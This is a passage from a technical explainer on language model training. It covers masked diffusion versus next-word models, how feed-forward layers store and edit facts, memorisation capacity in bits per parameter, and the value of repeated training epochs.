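Developers still use masked-word training for encoders, which remain common in search and classification. Weller and colleagues counted 90 million downloads of the basic BERT model in March 2025. However, they found that the models at the very top of the rankings for text vectors were adapted next-word models with 7 billion parameters or more. They suspect that an encoder with 3 billion parameters would beat these models, but large encoders are rare.

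Chat models mostly use next-word training, which *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) still describes as the mainstream method. Feedback training needs a model that writes answers for people to judge, and encoders don't normally write, so it is uncommon for a model to go through both masked-word pretraining and human feedback training. Most findings about masked-word training come from encoders and most findings about feedback training come from next-word models, so readers can't simply combine the two sets of results.

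### Masked diffusion models

The exception is the masked diffusion language model, which trains by filling in blanks and can also write. The best-known example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. Where BERT hides a fixed 15 per cent of the tokens, LLaDA's training program draws a new masking rate t between 0 and 1 for every text and hides each token with probability t. The loss is

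L = −E[ (1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̃) ], summed over the hidden positions

E stands for the average over texts, masking rates and choices of which tokens to hide. The factor 1/t compensates for the varying number of hidden tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a rate of 0.1 gives about 100 predictions with a weight of 10 each, and a rate of 0.5 gives about 500 with a weight of 2. In the general update formula, the coefficient c is now 1/t at hidden tokens and 0 elsewhere.

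At very low rates the factor becomes very large, which makes the gradient noisy. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) replace the factor with 1 during training and find that the models then learn more efficiently.

Diffusion models are trained on a signal from half of the tokens in a text on average, which is more than in BERT but half as many as in next-word training. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA MoE v2*, suggest this is why diffusion models need larger batches. For one computing budget, they estimated a best batch size of 3.4 million tokens, compared with 1.0 million under an earlier rule for next-word models.

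The random rate connects the loss to the probability of a whole text. Take the two-word text "Hong Kong" with both words hidden. The model can fill in "Hong" first and then predict "Kong" with "Hong" visible, or it can go the other way round. Each order gives a product of two probabilities, just as in next-word training. The products would agree in a perfect model, but in a real one they might be 0.02 and 0.01. If the program picks the order at random, the probability that it writes "Hong Kong" is the average, 0.015, and minus the logarithm of that is 4.20. The training loss averages the logarithms instead, which gives (3.91 + 4.61) / 2 = 4.26. The average of the negative logarithms can never be smaller than the negative logarithm of the average, so the loss is always an upper bound:

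−log p(text) ≤ L

Lowering the loss therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the probability of the training text. BERT's loss gives no such guarantee, because with 15 per cent masking the model hardly ever has to predict words in a nearly or completely blank text, as it would have to when starting to write.

To answer a question, the program

1. puts a row of mask tokens after the question,
2. has the model predict all the hidden words at once,
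3. keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and masks the others again,
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until no masks remain.

Because each step can fill in several words, the model may need far fewer passes through the network than a next-word model, which needs one for every token. But the model predicts the words in each step independently, so they may not fit together. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", which mixes "she sells" and "they sell". Using more steps reduces such errors but takes more time. In the basic method, a word stays fixed once the program has kept it, but newer versions can mask it again to correct mistakes. Many current models write in blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block, so that the length of the answer can vary.

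Training in both directions also helps recall. When Nie and colleagues asked for the preceding line of a poem instead of the next one, LLaDA did better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's much stronger next-word model.

### Diffusion and next-word models compared

Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a next-word model and a masked diffusion model on 50 million tokens of simple children's stories, using the same batch size and hardware. Each model trained for 20,000 steps, or between six and seven passes over the stories. Training took 108 minutes for the next-word model and 113 minutes for the diffusion model.

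The next-word model's loss on unseen stories reached its lowest point at step 14,000 and then rose slightly, so the model had begun to overfit. The diffusion model was still improving when training ended. Its training hides different words on each pass through the data, which may slow memorization. Larger studies also find that diffusion models gain more from repeated data. The lowest losses, 1.59 for the next-word model and 3.41 for the diffusion model, are not comparable because they measure different tasks.

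Vicentino then had each model write 1,000 stories. The next-word model began 99.8 per cent of its stories with "Once", and only 3.3 per cent had a unique five-word opening. The diffusion model gave 93.4 per cent of its stories a unique opening, but its grammar was worse. This is weaker evidence for diversity than it seems. "Once upon a time" is the most likely opening in the training data, so a model that matches the data should use it often, and some of the diffusion model's stories started in the middle of a scene. The sampling settings also differed, and only the diffusion model's included a penalty for repetition.

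The experiment is too small to settle much. It used one random seed and no tests of ability, and the diffusion model had 32 per cent more parameters. It does show that a step of diffusion training takes about as much computing as a step of next-word training, but estimates of how many steps a diffusion model needs vary widely. An earlier study found that masked diffusion takes 16 times as much computation as next-word training to reach the same likelihood. Nie and colleagues object that the comparison is unfair because the diffusion loss is only a bound, and that likelihood is an indirect measure of ability. In their own runs, which used up to about a thousand times more computation than the earlier study, LLaDA performed about as well as next-word models on six tests. Kuleshov and colleagues report that later work has made diffusion training more efficient, but they still regard its scaling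 as an open research area.

### The largest diffusion models

Masked diffusion models have grown quickly. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled them to 100 billion parameters, though it started from the weights of a next-word model. Models trained with masked diffusion from the start are smaller. The model in *LLaDA MoE v2* has 30 billion parameters, uses about 3 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 23.5 trillion tokens. On several tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, it comes close to Alibaba's Qwen3, a next-word model of the same size, with about 65 per cent as many training tokens.

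Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA on 12 trillion tokens. The base model averaged 63.9 on eight tests, about the same as Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 7B, which averaged 63.3. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, it averaged 67.1 on a slightly different set, while Qwen2.5 averaged 77.1. The researchers believe much of this gap comes from reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had and their model did not. Diffusion models can be trained on rewards and preferences, but the methods for doing so have to estimate the probability of an answer, which a next-word model can compute exactly.

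Diffusion also works without masks. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes DiffusionGemma, a Google model with 25 billion parameters that learns to repair text in which random words have replaced the original ones. Google made it by fine-tuning Gemma 4, a next-word model, and it writes about 1,500 tokens per second on a single processor. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* introduces Mercury 3, a commercial diffusion model more than 40 times as large as the company's first, which may not use masks either. Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two next-word models built for speed, on a range of tests and runs four to eight times as fast. No diffusion model has yet matched the leading next-word models in parameters, data or computation, according to Kuleshov and colleagues.

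## How do the weights store facts, and how much can they hold?

When a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", the answer has to come from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Most research on how the weights store such facts focuses on the feed-forward layers.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe the layer's two matrices, W₁ and W₂, as a kind of lookup table. If kᵢ is column i of W₁ and vᵢ is row i of W₂, the formula for the layer becomes (leaving out the second bias)

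mᵢ = max(0, x·kᵢ + bᵢ)

FFN(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ

Each key kᵢ detects a pattern, because the coefficient mᵢ is large when x points in a similar direction to kᵢ. The layer then adds the value vᵢ to its output in proportion to mᵢ, which raises the logits of tokens whose output vectors resemble vᵢ. Researchers often call a key and its value a neuron. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.

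Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer next-word model with 4,096 pairs in each layer. For each of 160 random keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that produced the largest coefficients and asked graduate students to look for patterns that appeared in at least three of the pieces. They found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the lowest layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes", and one in the top layer to texts about television shows. Up to layer 9, most patterns concerned the wording, often just the last word. In higher layers, more of them concerned the meaning.

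To read a value, the researchers multiplied it by the output matrix, as if it were the model's final vector, and took the most probable token. In the upper layers, for up to 3.5 per cent of the pairs, this token was the next word in the text that activated the key most strongly. That is far above the chance rate of 0.0004 per cent, but it also means few pairs work as a simple rule for predicting one word after one pattern. A typical text activates 10 to 50 per cent of the pairs in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value, so most predictions combine many pairs.

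Later work still uses this description. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the key-value pairs with sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to pick out readable features from a model's vectors.

### How a training step writes to the memory

Let δ be the error at the layer's output. For every pair with a positive coefficient, the outer-product rule gives the changes

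Δvᵢ = −η mᵢ δ

Δkᵢ = −η (δ·vᵢ) x

Pairs with a coefficient of zero don't change. Each active value moves in the direction −δ. Each active key gains a copy of the input x if its value already points in a direction that lowers the loss, and loses one if its value points the other way. Katz and colleagues call this mechanism "imprint and shift", because the step imprints the input on W₁ and shifts the output of W₂ towards the target word.

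Only the right token has a negative error, so at the top of the network, moving along −δ adds some of that token's output vector and subtracts some of the other tokens' vectors. This is why the shift goes towards the target. The error at the top also reaches the lower layers directly, mixed with errors that have passed through the layers in between.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this by editing a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". In the layer they show, the input x resembled the vector for "team". The edit therefore added something like the "team" vector to the keys or subtracted it from them, and moved the values towards "Paris".

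In a simple example, the vocabulary contains only "Paris", with output vector (1, 0), and "Barcelona", with output vector (0, 1). A single pair produces the final vector, the input is x = (1, 0.5) and the learning rate is 0.1. The model initially prefers "Barcelona", and the error is δ = (−0.881, 0.881).

| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Key | (2, 0) | (1.912, −0.044) |
| Coefficient | 2 | 1.890 |
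| Value | (0, 1) | (0.176, 0.824) |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.119 | 0.227 |

Because the old value raised the probability of "Barcelona", the update subtracts a small multiple of x from the key and moves the value towards "Paris". If a prompt about another footballer produced a similar x, the probability of "Paris" would also rise, whether or not he plays there.

Katz and colleagues then tried writing facts without computing any gradient. They ran the model once on the prompt, took the coefficients at the prompt's last token, and formed the outer product of these coefficients and the target's output vector. They then added a multiple of this product to one layer's W₂. In 1,000 trials on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, this was about as successful as the best editing methods on the edited prompt. It did worse than the best of them on reworded prompts and at leaving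 other facts unchanged.

These experiments used plain gradient descent on one prompt at a time. A pretraining step adds up the errors from millions of tokens, and Adam or Muon then rescales the sum, so a single fact is unlikely to leave such a clear trace in any one step.

### Looking for the location of a fact

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched BERT, a masked-word model, for neurons linked to individual facts. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For each neuron at the blank, they raised its coefficient from zero to its normal value in small steps and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. They kept only the neurons that scored highly for most wordings of the same fact.

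This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact out of 36,864, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted a threshold until the average lay between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being active had almost no effect. The selected neurons clearly matter, but the right answer kept about 70 per cent of its probability without them, so the fact can't be stored only there.

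For next-word models, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing. It uses three runs:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save the vectors at every layer and position.
2. They add random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model will probably no longer predict "Seattle".
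3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one of the saved vectors, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Attention in higher layers then carries this information to the end of the prompt.

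The contrast between the top layers in BERT and the middle layers in GPT-2 XL may not come from the difference between masked-word and next-word training. Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where the model makes its prediction, while the middle layers that Meng and colleagues found affect the prediction from an earlier position in the text.

To test their account, Meng and colleagues built ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing W₂ in one layer. ROME takes the whole vector of coefficients at the subject's last token, k, and searches for an output vector v that makes the model give the new answer. It then makes the change

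ΔW₂ = uᵀ(v − kW₂) / (u·k), with u = kC⁻¹

The matrix C records how the coefficients vary together over Wikipedia text, and using it helps keep the change from disturbing other facts. After the edit, k produces exactly v. The change has rank one, like a gradient step on a single token. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that editing a fact doesn't work best in the layers where causal tracing indicates it is stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a next-word model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to edit each fact in nine different layers. The edits achieved at least 96 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability in every layer except the last, even though tracing placed many of the facts in other layers. The choice of layer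 explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

ROME succeeded almost everywhere, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the link between tracing results and editing success was also weak with three other editing methods, and when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Layers add to a shared running vector, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact, but it means a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was originally stored.

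Wang and Veitch (2025) strengthened the objection in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using a different behaviour, truthfulness. Earlier work had linked truthfulness to 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (parallel units within the attention layers) of a 7-billion-parameter model. Simple edits worked much better in these heads than in random ones. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, editing 16 random heads worked just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as training the whole model to be truthful.

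Transformers can store facts without feed-forward layers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) removed these layers from some transformers, and with enough training these models stored nearly as much per parameter as models that kept them. In ordinary transformers, feed-forward layers do take part in recalling facts, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that each fact is stored in one place.

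### Capacity in bits per parameter

Researchers can measure how much a model stores without knowing where. They use made-up data so the model can't work out the answers from anything else it has learned. A fact with two equally likely values takes one bit to store, and a date of birth in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, which has 67,200 possible values, takes about 16 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and a city of work. They trained next-word models on short biographies with varied wording, then calculated from the models' predictions how many bits of these facts the weights must contain. The result was about 2 bits per parameter for models of many shapes and sizes after each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit after 100 times.

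In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits. The number of bits needed to encode a string using a trained model is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. If a string needs only 100 bits, the model has memorised the other 604. As the researchers added strings to the training data, the total number of bits memorised rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter.

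The two figures differ partly because they count different things. In the random strings, every token counts, and the model only has to continue a text exactly as it saw it. In the biographies, most of the words are phrasing that doesn't count. The model still has to learn this phrasing and connect a name with its facts across many different sentences, which presumably takes up some of its capacity. Training time also differed. One of Morris and colleagues' models, with 6.9 million parameters, had room for about 35,000 strings, and if trained on that many, it would have seen each one more than 50,000 times. It is unclear how much each difference contributes.

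For a model with one billion parameters, the figures imply:

| | Random strings | Facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per parameter | 3.6 | 2 |
| Total capacity | 3.6 billion bits (450 megabytes) | 2 billion bits (250 megabytes) |
| Share of a 16-bit weight | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| Equivalent | 5 million strings | About 40 million people |

If such a model trained on a trillion tokens, it could store at most 0.0036 bits per token, so it could memorise only a tiny part of the text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised the details of individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data than they could hold, they memorised less about each passage and became better at predicting text they had not seen.

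A billion parameters is also 50 times as many as the largest models behind the 3.6-bit figure had, and real training data is less favourable for storing facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, models that saw each fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. When a special token was put in front of the useful passages, they stored half as much.

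Most of the 16 bits in a weight don't seem to hold any facts. When Morris and colleagues trained the same models with 32 bits per weight instead of 16, capacity rose by only 9 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained models to 8 bits per weight without losing any knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

### Measurements from 2026

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a list of random facts without error. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to an object, and every subject and object had its own token. For up to 49,920 facts, the vector length the model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They see this as evidence against the earlier finding that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters.

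However, their comparison leaves out the table of token vectors, which gains a row for every new subject. At 49,920 facts, this table held 99 per cent of the parameters, while the attention and feed-forward layers had 4,617. With all parameters included, the six largest sets of facts gave 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, almost the same as Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

A chat model has a fixed vocabulary and can't add a token for every person it learns about. Basareh and colleagues came closer to this situation by shrinking the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 192 while keeping the number of facts at 9,216. The vectors had to grow from 6 numbers to 45. By the researchers' formula for the parameter count, about three quarters of the parameters were now in the attention and feed-forward layers, and the capacity works out to about 1.8 bits per parameter. The figure of roughly 2 bits therefore seems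 to depend little on where in the network the parameters are. It may even hold for the small sets of extra weights that developers add in LoRA fine-tuning. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2.00 bits for these.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, for two-layer models that memorised one random label for each four-token input. Training settings may explain part of the gap. Basareh and colleagues tuned their settings very thoroughly, and when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, their models needed far more parameters to store the same facts. All these measurements come from models that predict the next token, so they may not apply to encoders.

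*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about facts ranging from famous to very obscure. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of correct answers by about the same amount. This is compatible with models storing a fixed number of bits per parameter, because obscure facts far outnumber famous ones, so a model has to store many more facts to answer a few more questions. Newer models did not know significantly more than older ones of the same size, although reasoning ability at a given size has improved quickly.

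Li also found that in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicts knowledge better than the number in use. Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same, with a model using 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time losing only about a quarter of its capacity. The amount of knowledge the largest DeepSeek-V4 model can store should therefore depend mainly on its full 1.6 trillion parameters, which at 2 bits each could hold about 400 gigabytes of facts.

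## What do repeated passes over the same text do?

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) measures what one exposure to a fact does to a model. The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 short passages about fictional people and institutions. They then resumed pretraining OLMo, an open next-word model, from saved copies and put these passages into some of the training batches. One passage credited a political reform on Mars to "Zorgon's leadership", and the researchers measured the probability the model gave those words after every training step.

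### How a fact builds up and fades

The probability rose as soon as the model had trained on the passage. It kept rising for a few steps, because Adam's running average carries part of each gradient forward, and then it fell. When the passage came back 100 steps later, the probability rose again before the first gain had disappeared, so the gains added up over ten exposures. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model learns a fact by accumulating small increases faster than it loses them.

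The losses come from training on other texts whose vectors overlap with those of the Mars passage. Each step does little damage, but the model trains on about 200,000 other texts in the 100 steps between two exposures.

Forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. The share of the gain that the model loses between step t₁ and step t₂ after the last exposure is about

a log(t₂/t₁)

where a is a decay constant. The model therefore loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

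The researchers also tested whether the model could complete a reworded sentence, or one that combined several statements from the passage. Seeing the identical passage ten times gave larger immediate gains on all these tests than seeing ten paraphrases, but the model forgot faster. For the original sentence, a was 0.25 with identical copies and 0.21 with paraphrases, measured in a model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens. After 2,000 steps, the two methods gave similar results. In a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, paraphrases no longer slowed forgetting for reworded sentences, so their advantage is uncertain.

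The model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion, but longer pretraining didn't make a model learn new facts faster. With batches of 128 texts instead of 2,048, each exposure had a larger effect, but the model also forgot faster. This makes sense because each text contributes a larger share of the gradient in a small batch, as do the texts that come after it.

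Chang and colleagues suggest that if the interval between exposures to a fact exceeds a certain length, the model loses the whole gain each time and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. This would explain why models know little about obscure subjects. But they estimated that length by extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale until it reached zero, and real forgetting may level off before then.

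### Passages a model can recite

If a passage appears often enough, the model may learn to reproduce it word for word. To test for this, researchers give the model the beginning of a training text and check whether it continues with exactly the same tokens. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls text that passes this test discoverably memorised. According to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), memorisation increases with the number of copies in the training data, the size of the model and the length of the text it is given to continue. *FictionalQA* (2025), summarising earlier work, notes that larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorise a text.

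A language model retains some passages after only a few exposures but needs many to retain others. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied why this happens in Pythia, a family of open next-word models. If g is the gradient of the loss on a passage, a small weight update ΔW changes that loss by about g·ΔW, the sum of the products of matching entries. An update that points against g improves the model's prediction of the passage, one along g worsens it, and one at right angles to g has almost no effect.

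They compared 32 memorised passages that appeared more than five times in the training data with 32 that appeared five times or fewer. For most of training, updates from other texts tended to weaken the model's memory of the frequent passages but had almost no effect on its memory of the rare ones. Training on other texts therefore keeps overwriting the frequent passages, and further copies have to restore them. The rare passages seem to depend on directions in the weights that updates from other texts hardly change.

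The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Eichin and colleagues simulated updates at saved points in training, without the running averages the original optimiser had kept. They also couldn't reproduce 10 to 20 per cent of the passages earlier work had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

A model that recites a passage did not necessarily memorise it from an exact copy. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages from the training data, and a model trained on the remaining data could still complete a significant share of them. Near-copies and predictable wording may account for this. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running the same test on similar texts that were not in the training data.

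### What a repeated token is worth

Developers repeat text mainly because they run out of good new text. What matters to them is how much another pass improves predictions on text the model has not seen. Four quantities describe such a training run:

- N is the number of parameters.
- U is the number of unique tokens in the corpus.
- R is the number of epochs, counting the first.
- D = RU is the total number of tokens the model trains on.

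Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 next-word models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion unique tokens, repeated for four passes. Its loss on held-out text was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens. Many developers concluded that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as training on new text.

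Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − exp(−(R − 1)/15))

Training on a corpus for four epochs has the same effect as training once on 3.7 times as much text with no repeats. Sixteen epochs are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and no number of epochs can exceed the equivalent of 16 times. The formula that gives these figures has a constant of 15, which was fitted to training runs and is the same for every model and corpus.

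In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed that no single constant is right in general. For linear regression with a constant learning rate, they proved that repeated passes are nearly as good as fresh data as long as the number of passes is small compared with the logarithm of the number of examples. A larger dataset therefore supports more passes. They saw the same trend in language models trained on up to 200 billion repeated tokens.

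Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained next-word models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs, and found how much fresh text a model of the same size needed to reach the same loss in one epoch. If that amount is U_eq, the value of a repeated token is

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

Suppose a model trained four times on the same billion tokens does as well as one trained once on 3.4 billion fresh tokens. The three billion repeated tokens then replace 2.4 billion fresh ones, so η is 2.4/3, or 0.8.

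A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The value then fell, fastest in runs with few training tokens per parameter. After eight epochs, the average value of a repeated token was about 0.65 in runs with 300 tokens per parameter. In runs with 5 tokens per parameter, it was zero or negative, so the model would have done at least as well if training had stopped after the first epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula can't describe the negative values, because it never predicts harm from more repetition.

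Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the point where repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average. It is about

R_c ≈ 2.7 (D/N)^0.24

They also compared each run with one that used the same amount of computation on fresh text only. The extra loss from repetition was about

ΔL ≈ 0.0203 z^1.07, with z = (R − 1)N/U

This loss is in bits per byte of text, and z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. N includes the token vectors in the formula for z but not in the formula for R_c, which matters mostly for small models.

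If a model with 100 million parameters reads a billion unique tokens four times, z = 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and the extra loss is about 0.006. For a model with 400 million parameters and the same text, z is 1.2 and the extra loss is about 0.025. At four bytes per token, the extra loss lowers the probability of the right token by an average of about 1.5 per cent for the smaller model and about 7 per cent for the larger one.

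| Parameters | Unique tokens | z after 4 epochs | Extra loss | Critical epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 billion | 0.3 | 0.006 | 7.7 |
| 400 million | 1 billion | 1.2 | 0.025 | 4.9 |
| 400 million | 4 billion | 0.3 | 0.006 | 7.7 |

The last column accounts for D growing with the number of epochs. After 7.7 epochs, the smaller model has read 77 tokens per parameter, and 2.7 × 77^0.24 is again 7.7.

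The old rule of four epochs still works for a typical budget of 20 training tokens per parameter, where four epochs give a z of about 0.6 and add only about 0.01 to the loss. But the number of epochs a model can use depends on how much text it has for its size.

### Why larger models tolerate fewer epochs

The table shows that the larger model's problem is a shortage of unique text, because with four times as much text it tolerates as many epochs as the smaller model. Chai and Xiong confirmed this with two further sets of runs. In the first, models with 127 million to 2 billion parameters all trained on the same billion tokens, and the number of epochs that gave the lowest loss on new text fell from 15.3 for the smallest to 3.6 for the largest. In the second, the text grew in proportion to the model, and the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for ordinary web text.

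The likely reason is that a large model has room to memorise a small corpus. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, 2 billion parameters could hold about 7 bits for each of the billion tokens, which may be enough to store the corpus word for word. A model with 127 million parameters could hold less than half a bit per token, so it has to rely on patterns that many passages share, and these also help with new text.

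Memorisation also changes the error signal. Tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty barely change the weights on another pass. The remaining updates come from tokens it still predicts poorly, and it can improve on these only by learning details of the particular passage.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, saw signs of this when they trained pretrained models further on 100 million tokens of mathematical text. Accuracy rose until about the fiftieth epoch and then dropped sharply. On new text, the loss for easily predictable tokens stayed close to zero throughout, while the loss for hard tokens fell and then rose. These models had already learned general language from far more text, so the late peak in accuracy doesn't contradict Chai and Xiong.

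### Spacing and the choice of text

The order of the repetitions matters too. Chai and Xiong usually trained their models on the whole corpus before repeating any of it. When they repeated each portion several times in a row before moving on to the next, the loss on new text rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the portions within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01.

In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) suggest that a repeated text is most useful once the model has begun to forget it. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens without repetition. The model predicted recently read text better than new text, but most of this advantage disappeared within another 1 to 5 billion tokens. When they trained with repetition and let 4 billion tokens pass between two readings of a text, the loss fell as fast as with fresh text but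 stayed higher overall.

Their second experiment is less convincing. They mixed 800 million tokens of mathematics with varying amounts of web text, so that each epoch contained 850 million, 950 million or 1.6 billion tokens. Accuracy in mathematics peaked after about 30, 125 and 175 epochs respectively. But going from 850 to 950 million tokens makes the interval between repeats only 12 per cent longer, which can hardly explain a fourfold difference in when accuracy peaked. More varied text probably helped as well, since Zuo and colleagues found that a model trained on mathematics alone did much worse than one trained with just 6 per cent web text.

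Models can train on predictable text for fewer epochs before their loss on new text starts to rise. When Chai and Xiong trained models with 59 million parameters on different kinds of text, the loss on new computer code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point by the sixteenth epoch, while the loss on books had not risen. In another test, they split words into tokens at random, so that the same text produced different tokens in each epoch. This made results slightly worse at up to four epochs but much better at sixteen.

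### Why masking helps with repeated text

Masked-word training varies the text in a similar way. A next-word model trained on "The dog barked at the moon" ten times gets the same six problems each time, one for each word. Masked-word training can hide "moon" on one pass and "barked" on the next. It can hide each of the six words along with any combination of the other five, which makes 6 × 2⁵ = 192 different problems. At BERT's masking rate of 15 per cent, most of these combinations are rare, but longer texts have far more possible combinations.

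BERT made about forty passes over its corpus, ten times as many as the rule of thumb for next-word models. Devlin and colleagues put the corpus at 3.3 billion words. Although BERT used only ten fixed sets of masks, its training rarely included more than a few repeats of a passage with the same words masked.

The best measurements come from masked diffusion models such as LLaDA, which get new masks on every pass. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 masked diffusion models and 100 next-word models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the best next-word model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting. The diffusion loss is an upper bound on the model's true loss, so the real advantage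 may be larger.

They then fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to their own runs and got a constant of about 500 for diffusion models and about 31 for next-word models. The 31 is a fairer comparison than the constant of 15, which comes from different experiments. With the fitted constants, 100 epochs are worth one pass over 91 times as much fresh text for a diffusion model, and 31 times as much for a next-word model. The figure for next-word models is still too high, because those models got worse with so many epochs.

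The advantage requires a great deal of computation. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for diffusion models to overtake next-word models grows with the 2.17th power of the number of unique tokens, so twice as much text requires 4.5 times as much computation. Next-word training therefore remains the more computationally efficient choice for a developer with plenty of text.

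Diffusion models do overfit eventually. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used more than 21,000 training runs to estimate when this happens. The best number of epochs was roughly proportional to U^0.39/N^0.55, where U is the number of unique tokens and N is the number of parameters, so larger diffusion models also tolerate fewer epochs on a fixed corpus. For a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion unique tokens, the formula gives about 1,100 epochs. This estimate is unlikely to be tested soon because doing so would require training on more than a quadrillion tokens.

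### Masking or regularisation?

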